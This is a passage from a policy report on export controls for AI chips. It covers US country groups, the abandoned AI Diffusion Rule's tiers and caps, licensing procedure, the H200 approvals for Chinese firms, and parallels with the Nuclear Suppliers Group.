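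Dutch Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen said on 25 November, during a visit to Beijing, that his government is trying to stop the bill. Washington has considerable leverage, because ASML makes the light sources for its lithography machines in California. But a successful threat may lead ASML's managers to depend less on American parts, and it would make the next quiet agreement with The Hague harder to reach.

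By early December 2026 the bill had not become law, but its chances had improved greatly. Anonymous sources told Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to China*, that congressional leaders had cleared it for inclusion in the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for more than half a century. Negotiators had also softened the MATCH Act's rules on servicing, so that foreign companies would need American permission to maintain restricted machines rather than being banned from doing so.

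### A new regime of suppliers

Some former officials and researchers would prefer a permanent group to a series of deadlines. In June 2023, Wolf and Weinstein's *Authority for Plurilateral Controls and a Multilateral Export Control Regime Are Needed* argued for a fifth regime alongside the existing four. The new regime would let allies adopt controls that Russia blocks elsewhere. It could also address problems the four were not designed for, such as the use of commercial technology for surveillance or China's policy of sharing civilian technology with its armed forces.

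Since a new regime could take years, one proposal is for the allies to begin by agreeing which legal powers and resources every national export control agency should have. The powers would include controlling items outside the regimes' lists and restricting particular countries, buyers and uses. A common list achieves less if only some governments can apply it to a suspicious buyer.

Wolf and Weinstein had heard objections to the idea: officials were already overworked, nobody had a clear plan for the members or the technologies, and countries that trade heavily with China feared retaliation. They replied that legislatures could pay for more specialists and that the allies could write the missing plan together. They also thought the alternatives were worse, because unilateral American controls eventually stop working and create friction with allies.

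The best evidence for controlling chips without consensus was the coalition that restricted exports to Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. It showed that allied governments could move quickly outside the export control regimes. But those governments were responding to a war in Europe, and most of them had much less trade to lose with Russia than with China, so their speed then is a poor guide to how a chip regime would work.

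A chip regime would also need Taiwan, whose disputed status has helped keep it out of Wassenaar. The new regime's founders could write admission rules that avoid the question of statehood, as the World Trade Organization did when it admitted Taiwan as a "separate customs territory".

### How the Nuclear Suppliers Group began

The Nuclear Suppliers Group is now the best-known example of cooperation between suppliers, but it took more than fifteen years to become fully functional. In *Finally a functional regime*, Stewart (2025) uses British archives to show that the group completed little of its original programme in the 1970s.

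After India's nuclear test in 1974, the United States invited only Britain, France, West Germany, Canada, Japan and the Soviet Union to talks on nuclear exports. American officials kept the group small to make agreement more likely, and they included the Soviet Union, despite the Cold War, because it was a major supplier. The seven countries soon agreed on a list of nuclear goods and most of the conditions for selling them. By the time they published their guidelines in 1978, the group had grown to fifteen.

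France refused to make buyers place all their nuclear facilities under international safeguards as a condition of supply. It did not want to create a CoCom for nuclear technology, and it objected to rules that favoured members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it had not joined. It did accept common rules to stop suppliers from competing by offering weaker safeguards. With the question of safeguards on all facilities unresolved, the Nuclear Suppliers Group stopped meeting in 1978 and did not meet again until 1991.

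The interruption slowed the suppliers' response to gaps in their controls. Britain had learned as early as 1976 that Pakistan was buying dual-use goods that no export control covered, but without a forum, the suppliers took several years to coordinate controls on particular items. They returned to the unfinished work only after investigators discovered Iraq's secret nuclear programme. In the early 1990s the group added dual-use controls, required safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear facilities, and set up membership criteria and regular exchanges of information.

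The history supports starting a chip regime with the few countries that make the important products. It also shows that keeping Russia out would not guarantee agreement, since a Western supplier held out in the 1970s. The governments behind the 2023 agreement on chipmaking tools are roughly where the nuclear suppliers were in 1978. They have overlapping controls but have published no membership rules and no commitment to tell one another when they refuse a sale.

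## Deciding which countries may buy freely

Governments that agree on which chips to control still have to decide where the controls apply. If exporters needed a licence for every foreign sale, officials would spend much of their time approving shipments to close allies. If only sales to China needed a licence, Chinese buyers could order through a neighbouring country. The United States therefore sorts countries into groups, and it has regrouped them for AI chips several times since 2023.

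### The country groups in US law

The EAR place countries in lettered groups, and one country can appear in several of them. Group A has six columns, and the first four record membership of the four export control regimes. Until 2015 the first column listed the members of CoCom, which had closed in 1994. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* (2015) replaced them with the Wassenaar states. The columns leave out some regime members. According to the notes in the bureau's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, the Wassenaar column omits Malta, Russia and Ukraine, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group column omits China, Russia and Belarus.

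The other two columns, A:5 and A:6, reflect how far the US government trusts a country. They determine which countries can receive goods under Strategic Trade Authorization, one of the broadest exceptions to the individual licence requirement. Countries in A:5, which include most of America's main allies, can receive many military and sensitive dual-use goods this way, while those in A:6, such as Israel, Singapore and Taiwan, can receive fewer. Group B covers most of the world and gives access to narrower exceptions, such as one for low-value shipments.

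Group D lists countries of concern. Its five columns stand for national security, nuclear weapons, chemical and biological weapons, missiles, and US arms embargoes. Being listed in Group D rules out some of the exceptions that Group B allows. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) gives the example of a drone under missile controls. While the UAE was in the missile column, an American company could not use the temporary-export exception to display such a drone at a trade show there.

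For most goods, a separate chart shows whether the exporter needs a licence, and these groups affect only the exceptions. For AI chips, the groups also determine whether a licence is required. In mid-2026 BIS enforced the requirement for destinations in the national-security, missile or arms-embargo columns (D:1, D:4 and D:5), unless they were also in A:5 or A:6. Exports to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country needed a licence wherever the companies were located.

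| Country | Regime columns | Trust column | Columns of concern | Licence for an AI chip, mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | All four | A:5 | None | No |
| Israel | None | A:6 | Nuclear, chemical and biological, missile | No |
| Kazakhstan | Nuclear Suppliers Group | None | National security, chemical and biological | Yes |
| Saudi Arabia | None | None | Chemical and biological, missile | Yes |
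| Malaysia | None | None | None | No |

BIS had reused country categories made for weapons, and they were a poor guide to where chips might be diverted. Saudi Arabia needed a licence because it was listed as a missile concern, which has nothing to do with data centres. Malaysia was not listed for any concern and needed no licence, although it had become one of the main places where Chinese companies rented AI chips.

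### The computer tiers of the 1990s

The US government had rationed computing power by country once before. In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers and gave each tier a different limit on computer performance, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

- **Tier 1** covered Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Australia and a few others, which could buy computers of any speed without a licence.
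- **Tier 2** covered South Korea, several central European countries and most of Latin America, Africa and South-East Asia. Exporters needed a licence above 10,000 MTOPS.
- **Tier 3** covered about fifty countries, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. The limit was 2,000 MTOPS for military users and 7,000 for civilians.
- **Tier 4** covered countries such as Iran, Iraq and North Korea, which could buy almost nothing.

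Tier 3 was the weak point, because the exporter had to judge whether a customer was civilian. In 1996 the American company Silicon Graphics sold computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, Chelyabinsk-70, without a licence. Congress responded in late 1997 by requiring exporters to notify the government before shipping any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country.

The notices soon covered ordinary business machines. In January 2001 the administration merged Tier 2 into Tier 1, and by early 2002 the government had raised the Tier 3 limit so far that the tiers had lost most of their effect. Washington relaxed the controls because fast computers had become ordinary goods, not because China and Russia had become more trustworthy in those six years.

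The tiers limited the speed of each machine but not how many a country could buy. Rationing computing power later would require counting the total purchased.

### How the AI Diffusion Rule worked

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which did count the total. It required a licence to send data-centre chips in entry 3A090.a to any country, then eased that requirement by tier. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archived copy of the regulatory text, lists eighteen favoured destinations besides the United States: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan.

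Companies in these places could buy without individual licences or limits on quantity if their ultimate parent also had its headquarters in one of them. A Polish company's subsidiary in Berlin did not qualify, because Poland was not one of these places. The buyer also had to certify, among other things, that it would not pass the chips to companies elsewhere without permission.

The bottom tier consisted of Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, including China and Russia, and BIS would refuse exports to them by default. Every other country was in the middle tier. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025) puts the number of countries with capped purchases at about 120.

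BIS expressed the caps in total processing performance (TPP), added up over all the chips. One Nvidia H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the limits convert roughly as follows:

| Limit | Combined TPP | In H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Low-volume exemption, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Licensed sales to one country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| The same, with assurances from its government | Up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
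| National authorisation, per company and country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| National authorisation, per company and country, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

A university in Chile that wanted 500 H100s could use the low-volume exemption. The exporter would have to get a certificate from the buyer, send BIS a copy and, for an order of this size, notify BIS before shipping. A Chilean company that wanted 10,000 would need a licence. BIS would presume approval as long as licensed sales to Chile since the start of 2025 stayed within the cap, and would refuse further applications after that. BIS counted only licensed chips towards the cap, not low-volume purchases.

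Large data-centre operators could avoid the country cap by getting one of two authorisations. The national authorisation covered a single country and had its own limit, which rose every quarter until 2027. It depended on an arrangement between that country's government and the US government. The universal authorisation was open only to companies from the top tier and let them build almost anywhere. However, they could put no more than 25 per cent of their AI computing power outside the top tier, and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. An American company with a million H100s could therefore have installed up to 70,000 in Malaysia, more than Malaysia's entire allocation for licensed sales.

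Operators with either authorisation had to meet demanding security standards. An independent assessor had to certify their cybersecurity every year, their server rooms could have no windows, and they had to account for their chips in twice-yearly reports to BIS. They also had to vet their staff, their owners and, to some extent, their suppliers. The rule was thus meant to use access to chips to spread American security practices to data centres in the middle tier.

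### How the tiers compared with Wassenaar membership

Of the eighteen favoured destinations, seventeen were participating states of the Wassenaar Arrangement, and the exception was Taiwan. At first sight the top tier looks like a list of regime members with Taiwan added. But the Arrangement has 42 participants, as the Wassenaar Arrangement confirmed in December 2025. Without the United States and the seventeen, 24 remain. Russia was in the bottom tier, and the other 23 were in the middle:

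- sixteen EU members: Austria, Bulgaria, Croatia, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Greece, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Malta, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia
- seven others: Argentina, India, Mexico, South Africa, Switzerland, Türkiye and Ukraine

Cyprus, which is outside Wassenaar, brings the number of EU members in the middle tier to seventeen, against ten in the top tier.

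Military alliances don't explain the list either. Nineteen NATO members, including Poland and Türkiye, were in the middle tier, while Ireland, which belongs to no military alliance, was in the top one. The rule even departed from BIS's own judgments about which countries to trust. Poland, Greece, Switzerland and India were all in column A:5, so they could receive sensitive military goods on the most favourable terms in the EAR, but they faced a limit on how many AI chips they could buy.

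The list better fits the chip industry and America's closest intelligence ties. It includes Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies make the chips, memory and machines that American controls depend on. It also includes Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, America's partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. These reasons leave much unexplained, such as why the list includes Spain but not Portugal.

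The tiered rule also took account of how many chips a country's companies bought, who owned those companies and how well they guarded their data centres. Wassenaar membership doesn't depend on any of these.

### The dispute over the tiers

Nvidia, which had an obvious interest in sales, attacked the rule on the day of its release. Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes a company vice president who wrote that the rules "would do nothing to enhance US security" and risked wasting America's technological lead. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, made a more specific version of this argument in February 2025, warning that customers in the middle tier would doubt whether they could get enough American chips in future and would turn to Chinese suppliers.

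Two European commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, objected the same day as Nvidia. They called chip sales to the EU an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Dividing the EU also caused a practical problem, because goods move freely between its member states. A cloud company could have imported thousands of chips into Germany without a licence, but it would generally have needed American permission to move them from Berlin to a customer in Warsaw.

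Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, defended the rule as a way to keep the most advanced AI technology from adversaries while sharing its benefits with partner countries. Defenders could point out that few middle-tier countries were anywhere near 50,000 advanced chips, that a government could double its allocation by giving assurances, and that the operator authorisations allowed far more. The AI company Anthropic supported the rule in the spring of 2025 but wanted more chips for middle-tier countries with secure data centres. It also wanted a lower limit for the low-volume exemption, because smugglers could split a large purchase into orders of fewer than 1,700 chips.

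The defenders were right that the caps would not have affected most countries at first, but the caps were tight for countries with large AI ambitions. In 2024 the American company xAI had about 100,000 H100s in a single cluster, twice as many as a middle-tier country could license in three years without assurances. The authorisations could have solved this, but only after negotiations between governments, and Poland had reason to ask why an ally with strict export controls of its own had to negotiate at all.

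The defenders' best argument was that Chinese buyers could set up companies in any country exempt from licensing, so a worldwide requirement with easy terms for trusted buyers closed more routes than a list of suspicious countries. That is a reason to require licences worldwide, but it doesn't show that the line between the tiers was in the right place.

Nobody could test these claims, because the rule never came into use. The Bureau of Industry and Security had given companies 120 days to comply and a year to meet the main security standards for data centres, according to its *Advanced Compute Resources* (2025). The Trump administration dropped the rule just before the first deadline.

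### Eighteen months without a settled rule

The announcement of 13 May 2025 left the AI Diffusion Rule in the regulations, where it had replaced the narrower requirement of 2023. BIS did not enforce the rule's worldwide requirement and in practice went back to the older list of destinations. It was less clear whether a company headquartered in China still needed a licence for chips in a country outside Group D. BIS did not confirm that it did until 31 May 2026 (Wise, 2026, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*).

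Countries moved between groups as a result of diplomacy. In October 2025 the White House announced a change of policy towards Cambodia, and in February 2026 BIS removed the country from the arms-embargo column, according to Mondaq's *Bureau of Industry and Security Issues Final Rule Removing Cambodia* (2026). Cambodia remains in the national-security column, so chips sent there still need a licence. The law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes a wider shift towards using export controls as a tool of foreign policy.

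The UAE gained the most. On 10 July 2026 BIS removed it from the missile and the chemical and biological columns and added it to A:5. When BIS moved India from A:6 to A:5, it cited India's status as a Major Defense Partner and its membership of three regimes (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2018). The UAE became a Major Defense Partner in 2024 but belongs to none of the four regimes.

According to the Federal Register, BIS also considered the UAE's help against Iran, its position as America's largest trading partner in the Middle East, and its investments of more than $1 trillion in the United States. Some of BIS's reasons did concern export controls. The UAE has built up its own control system, and BIS stations an export control officer there to watch for diversion.

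Press reports said that the UAE could now buy advanced chips without licences. National Law Review's *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* (2026) corrects them, because BIS wrote a special requirement for the UAE into the same rule. A sale still needs a licence unless the recipient and all end users are on a list of approved buyers. The list includes:

- government agencies, but not companies that the government owns
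- named American AI companies and their subsidiaries in the UAE
- two AI companies based in the UAE, which must become US companies by 6 April 2027 or apply to keep their approval

BIS treats other applications favourably. In November 2026 it confirmed that it would presume approval for most sales of advanced chips to the UAE, as Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains. So the UAE is in the same country group as Poland, but its companies must each qualify for the benefits individually.

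### The five countries of November 2026

The remote access rule of 16 November 2026 deleted the tiers, the caps, the low-volume exemption and the data-centre authorisations. Morrison Foerster notes that it also put the older licence requirement for Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 back into the text. None of the 23 Wassenaar members from the middle tier is in Group D, so exporting AI chips to them no longer requires a licence on the basis of destination alone. Other controls still apply to them, including a new one on data centres that serve Chinese companies.

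BIS then added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, raising the number of countries with a licence requirement from about 40 to about 45, according to Legal 500. Officials said all five posed "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". They had to name the countries individually because they could not have singled them out using an existing country group. Singapore is in A:6, Brazil is in two of the regime columns, and Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand are only in Group B.

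The commerce secretary may add countries to the list after consulting either the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department will also watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and may respond by restricting imports or putting companies on the Entity List.

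For these five countries, the new requirement is in some ways stricter than the AI Diffusion Rule. If the imagined Malaysian operator's 100 servers each held eight H100s, the chips' combined TPP would be about 12.7 million, less than half the AI Diffusion Rule's low-volume limit. Under that rule, the sale would have needed a certificate and some notices. Since November it has needed a licence, however small the order, because only a few exceptions remain available, according to National Law Review. But there is no cap on how many chips BIS can license for Malaysia.

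### Four ways of choosing

Regime membership, alliance, bilateral deals and a record of diversion give quite different answers for the same countries.

| Country | Wassenaar member | US treaty ally | AI Diffusion Rule | Licence by destination, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | Yes | Yes | Middle tier | None |
| Ireland | Yes | No | Top tier | None |
| Taiwan | No | No | Top tier | None |
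| UAE | No | No | Middle tier | Needed except for approved buyers; approval presumed |
| Thailand | No | Yes | Middle tier | Needed; case by case |
| Singapore | No | No | Middle tier | Needed; case by case |
| Russia | Yes | No | Bottom tier | Needed; refusal presumed |

Sorting countries by regime membership applies the same public criterion to all of them, which makes it easier for other governments to accept. Membership is also some evidence that a country has a working export control system. But the United States would have to exclude Russia and include Taiwan as exceptions, and it would learn nothing more about Malaysia or Singapore from their non-membership, which they share with most countries.

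An allied government is more likely to share the aim of the controls and to help with an investigation, but its customs service may still be unable to find a mislabelled server. Thailand is a treaty ally of the United States, yet BIS counts it among the five countries with an elevated risk.

In a bilateral deal, Washington can ask for what it needs, such as named buyers, inspections or an on-site officer, and the terms can be as precise as the UAE's list of approved buyers. But a deal also reflects whatever else the two governments want from each other. An Emirati investment in an American factory does not stop a trader in Dubai from reselling chips. If other governments conclude that investment will get them better treatment, they have less reason to spend money on customs officers.

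Judging countries by their record of diversion comes closest to serving the purpose of the controls. A government can improve its position by changing its conduct, and in that respect the criterion resembles nonproliferation more than strategic denial. It works best if BIS tells the government what evidence it has and what would take the country off the list. However, officials can only act on routes they have discovered, and smugglers can move to a country with a clean record.

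For AI chips, a country's diversion record seems the best starting point of the four, with membership and enforcement help as evidence of how the country is likely to behave. But judging risk by country alone is crude, and BIS has begun to consider the buyer's nationality as well as the destination. An American cloud company can install chips in a Malaysian data centre without a licence if the exporter files monthly reports, while a Malaysian competitor has to wait for officials to examine its application.

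## Deciding licence applications

Whether the Malaysian operator gets its 100 servers depends on which officials read the application, what they can find out about the buyer and how much time they have.

### One application through the US system

The seller applies through the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s online system and has to describe the sale truthfully. BIS's *Part 750*, the part of the EAR on processing applications, makes a licence void from the date of issue if the seller obtained it with a false statement.

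BIS has nine days to check the classification and ask for anything missing. It then approves the application, announces that it intends to refuse it, or sends the file to other departments. Defense, Energy and State may review any application. AI chips fall under controls for regional stability, which concern Defense and State most. Each department has 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or refusal. A department that recommends refusal must give reasons and cite the legal basis. One that misses the deadline counts as having no objection.

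If the State Department would approve the sale but the Defense Department suspects that the operator will pass the servers to a Chinese company, the dispute can rise through three committees to the President.

| Stage | Who acts | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check | BIS | 9 | 9 |
| Recommendations | Reviewing departments | 30 | 39 |
| Operating Committee | Its chair decides | 14 | 53 |
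| Time to appeal | Dissenting department | 5 | 58 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Majority vote | 11 | 69 |
| Time to appeal | Head of the department | 5 | 74 |
| Export Administration Review Board | Majority vote | 11 | 85 |
| Time to appeal to the President | Head of the department | 5 | 90 |

The Commerce Department has the advantage in the early rounds of a dispute over a licence. It appoints the chair of the Operating Committee, who hears the other departments but decides without a vote. A department that loses there needs a senior presidential appointee to sign its appeal, so it has to care a good deal about a case to pursue it. In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2026) voted 44 to 0 for a bill on reviewing this process.

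The steps add up to 90 days, the legal limit for deciding a case or referring it to the President. Cases can take much longer because the count often stops, for instance while American officials check the buyer or the seller negotiates conditions.

If BIS intends to refuse an application, it sends the seller a letter explaining why, as far as secrecy allows, and describing changes that might lead to approval. The seller has 20 days to respond. Unless BIS changes its mind, the refusal becomes final 45 days after the letter, and the seller then has 45 days to appeal. An approval covers only the goods, parties and uses in the application, and the seller must tell the operator about any conditions.

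### Where officials start from

BIS publishes a review policy for each kind of sale. Under a presumption of approval, which covers most chip sales to the UAE, officials grant the licence unless they find a reason not to. Under case-by-case review, as with chip sales to Malaysia, they start with no presumption either way. Under a presumption of denial, the seller has to persuade them to make an exception.

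None of these policies determines whether a licence is granted, but they strongly affect who applies. When the Bureau of Industry and Security moved the H200 from presumed denial to case-by-case review in January 2026, it expected about 100 more applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when they have a real chance of approval.

Approval rates are a poor measure of strictness. Michael McCaul, then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that BIS had denied only 8 per cent of licences for Chinese companies on the Entity List and had approved sales worth more than $23 billion. BIS and export lawyers replied that most companies do not apply if they expect a refusal (Export Compliance Daily, 2024).

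The January policy also treats the same Chinese company differently depending on where it puts the chips. BIS reviews applications to export H200s to an Alibaba data centre in China case by case, but presumes denial if the data centre is in Singapore. The rule contains no explanation for this difference, which is hard to reconcile with a policy of limiting Alibaba's computing power.

### Conditions of supply in the nuclear trade

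Nuclear licensing requires more from the buyer's government. Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines, a supplier may sell items on the nuclear list, such as reactor fuel and enrichment equipment, only after the buyer's government has formally promised not to use them for a nuclear explosive. The buyer must also guard the material and keep all its nuclear activities under IAEA safeguards. It may pass the goods on only if the next recipient gives the same assurances. Even then, the supplier should refuse if it believes the sale would contribute to proliferation.

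The conditions for dual-use goods are lighter. The supplier obtains a statement of how and where the goods will be used, and an assurance that they will not be used for a nuclear weapon or in an unsafeguarded fuel cycle.

American licensing can also involve government assurances. If officials would otherwise have to reject an application, they can ask the State Department to obtain a promise from the buyer's government, and the 90-day clock stops while they wait. But the H200 policy relies on companies. The exporter certifies, among other things, that:

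- American customers will not have to wait longer for chips, and foundries will not divert capacity from them
- exports of the product to China and Macau will be at most half of its US sales, measured in total computing performance
- no military user will receive the chips or use them remotely
- the buyer screens its customers and has disclosed its remote users from China and seven other places

The first two conditions protect American customers, and the exporter can support them with its own records. The last two depend on what happens in China, where BIS has no equivalent of the IAEA's inspectors. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) points out that a buyer can redirect chips after import and that shell companies can hide the real user. China's policy of sharing technology between civilian companies and the armed forces makes the promise of civilian use even harder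 to check.

### When another supplier refuses the buyer

Suppose BIS refuses the Malaysian operator, and the operator asks a South Korean company for servers with comparable Korean chips. Suppose also that this sale needs a Korean licence but not an American one.

If the Nuclear Suppliers Group or the Australia Group covered the chips, the United States would have sent the other participants a confidential denial notice identifying the goods and the buyer it had refused. South Korea could not then approve an essentially identical sale without first consulting the United States. Officials call this the no-undercut rule, and the MTCR has one too. South Korea could still approve the sale after the consultation, but it would hear the American evidence before the servers left. American officials would also find it easier to refuse a sale knowing that a competitor could not take the order without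 their knowledge.

Wassenaar's rule is weaker. Participants report refusals for most dual-use goods in summary form twice a year, and refusals for the more sensitive ones individually within 60 days. If the United States had refused an essentially identical sale in the past three years, South Korea would not have to consult anyone before approving its own. It would only have to report the approval within 60 days, by which time the servers could be running in Malaysia.

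No regime lists AI chips, so even this weaker duty does not cover them. A group of chip suppliers could adopt the stronger rule without having to agree on every sale. The American procedure already allows for this, because the 90-day clock stops during consultations that a regime requires. US law already applies to many foreign-made chips, so the US government might gain most from learning which suspicious buyers Korea or Japan had refused.

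The rule would need changes for chips. The Australia Group applies it to sales of similar goods to the same recipient, but a chip buyer can easily set up a new company, so a chip rule would have to cover other companies with the same owners. It would also have to include refusals based on suspected diversion, although the group leaves out refusals under catch-all controls. The rule would work best for diversion, because most suppliers would accept that as a reason to refuse. South Korea might be less willing to give up a sale if the United States had refused a similar one to slow China's economy.

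### The H20 reversal and the payments

US licensing has been inconsistent even for a single chip. When BIS told Nvidia in April 2025 that the H20 needed a licence, it cited the risk that the chips would end up in Chinese supercomputers. In July, Nvidia announced that the government had assured it that licences would be granted, although neither the chip nor its likely buyers had changed.

In August, President Trump said that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from AI chip sales to China. The legal basis was doubtful, because the 2018 export control act forbids the government to charge a fee for considering a licence application, and the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

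For the H200, the administration collected the money through an import tariff instead. The January 2026 policy covers only exports from the United States and requires an American laboratory to test samples first, so chips made in Taiwan have to enter the country before going to China. The government raised tariffs at the same time on chips defined by the same performance thresholds (Morgan Lewis, *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China*, 2026). Tang and Tran describe this detour as a way to collect the 25 per cent tariff, so the testing requirement, which looks like a security check, also raises revenue.

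### How BIS handled the H200

The Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) reports that by 11 May 2026 BIS had approved 879,868 chips for companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million covered by 21 applications. The figures include AMD's comparable MI325X. They are public only because Brian Mast, who now chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the 2018 act to release licence information that is normally confidential. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) calls the release the most detailed disclosure in the act's history.

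Eastland and Ford report in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that BIS allowed Alibaba to buy 75,000 of the about 950,000 chips it requested. Tencent received permission for all 150,000 it requested, Baidu for all 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for all 4,000. Tencent had been on the Pentagon's list of companies with military ties since January 2025. The Pentagon added the other three in June 2026, after the approvals, having briefly named them in February. That list is separate from the Entity List and does not by itself block a licence, but these cases show that two departments could reach different views of the same buyer.

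Officials got little warning from the applications themselves. RedState's *House Drops Nvidia AI Chip License Records* (2026) quotes the committee as saying that every application listed the risk of diversion as "low". Yet some named intermediaries that the committee considers possible fronts for smuggling, including a company called New Matrix. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* cites a New York Times report that the company's listed premises were empty. A check before licensing should find an empty office, though that alone would not prove smuggling.

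The buyers also had a chance to comment on the conditions. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026), the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, gave Teter a draft in early 2026. Teter passed it to Chinese companies including Alibaba and ByteDance, collected their edits and presented their position on a call with several US departments. Buyers can show officials that a condition is unworkable, but these were the companies the conditions were supposed to restrain. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* reports that it is unclear whether the Commerce Department adopted any of the changes. This account of the interview comes from a summary by critics of the policy, not a full transcript.

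Accounts of the pace also differ. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who said Kessler had pressed staff to approve sales faster. Nvidia says that review and licensing took more than half a year and that BIS imposed strict conditions. Both accounts could be true if the pressure came late in a long review.

For months, few of the approved chips shipped. On 14 July, Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" to China so far (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). His statement also covered Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026).

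China also controlled imports of the chips. In August it approved the first H200 deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, under case-by-case import licences. Each company had to keep most of its US-approved allowance outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

Sales then rose, and Nvidia reported $2.4 billion from licensed chips of the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November it said that it had stopped shipping them to China but did not explain why, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. The same article reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Even at $20,000 each, $2.4 billion would pay for only 120,000 chips, so either Nvidia had not yet booked most of the 600,000 as sales or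 the estimate is too high.

At least one buyer may have got around the screening. The Straits Times cites a Reuters report that a Chinese university with close military ties bought H200s in October despite being on a US export blacklist. The January rule bars such a buyer from receiving the chips or using them remotely.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defended the administration's policy on 20 November, saying that "the proper chip restrictions are in place". Some members of Congress want a say in future decisions. A pending bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would let Congress block chip licences for countries such as China, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. A law already in force requires annual reports to Congress on certain licence applications, as Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export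 Licensing Information to Congress* explains. Because these reports come after the fact, they can expose inconsistent decisions but cannot stop a shipment.

### Whether BIS can carry the load

In fiscal year 2023, BIS received about 38,000 applications of all kinds and took an average of 38 days to process each one. Its budget, which also pays for writing and enforcing rules, was $191 million in fiscal 2025, and Congress raised it to about $235 million for 2026. In August 2025, press reports described thousands of applications waiting for decisions, and one US official called the backlog the longest in more than thirty years.

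BIS expected 100 applications under the H200 policy, a small number compared with 38,000. However, the 21 applications in the committee's records covered an average of more than 160,000 chips each, and officials have to look into the buyer, the intermediaries and the remote users for each application. The November 2026 rules add sales to five more countries and orders from many chip designers. BIS can probably process the forms, but it is much less likely to investigate every buyer properly. Officials under pressure may let applications wait or accept the exporter's word that the risk is low.

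Licensing agencies can reduce their workload by vetting a trusted buyer once instead of reviewing each sale. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has done this since 2007 through its validated end-user programme. An approved company can receive specified goods from any exporter without individual licences, but it must keep records and admit American inspectors. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) opened the programme to data centres in certain countries.

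BIS can also withdraw the status, as it did for three entities in December 2024 (Friedman and O'Casey, 2024, *Bureau of Industry and Security Final Rule Focuses on Advanced-Node Integrated Circuit*). In August 2025 it announced that the Chinese factories of Samsung and SK Hynix would lose theirs, and estimated that this would add about 1,000 licence applications a year. That is ten times the number it later expected from the H200 policy, which suggests how much work a few authorisations can save.

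BIS could examine the Malaysian operator's owners, customers and security arrangements once, then spend its time checking that the operator kept to the terms. The AI Diffusion Rule's abandoned data-centre authorisations used this approach. The remaining exemption for American-owned operators depends on where they are headquartered, so a Malaysian company cannot qualify for it by running a more secure data centre.

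## Controlling by end use and end user

BIS can examine a buyer only if the exporter has to apply for a licence, and a buyer who knows the control list can often order something just outside it. For example, the Nuclear Suppliers Group's entry for maraging steel covers steel with a strength of 1,950 megapascals or more. A customer who asks for 1,900 may get steel that is nearly as good for a centrifuge, and no official sees the order. If the group lowered the threshold to 1,900, the customer could ask for 1,850, and more toolmakers would need licences for ordinary steel. Catch-all controls avoid this problem because they depend on what the buyer will do with the goods.

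### Iraq and the first catch-all controls

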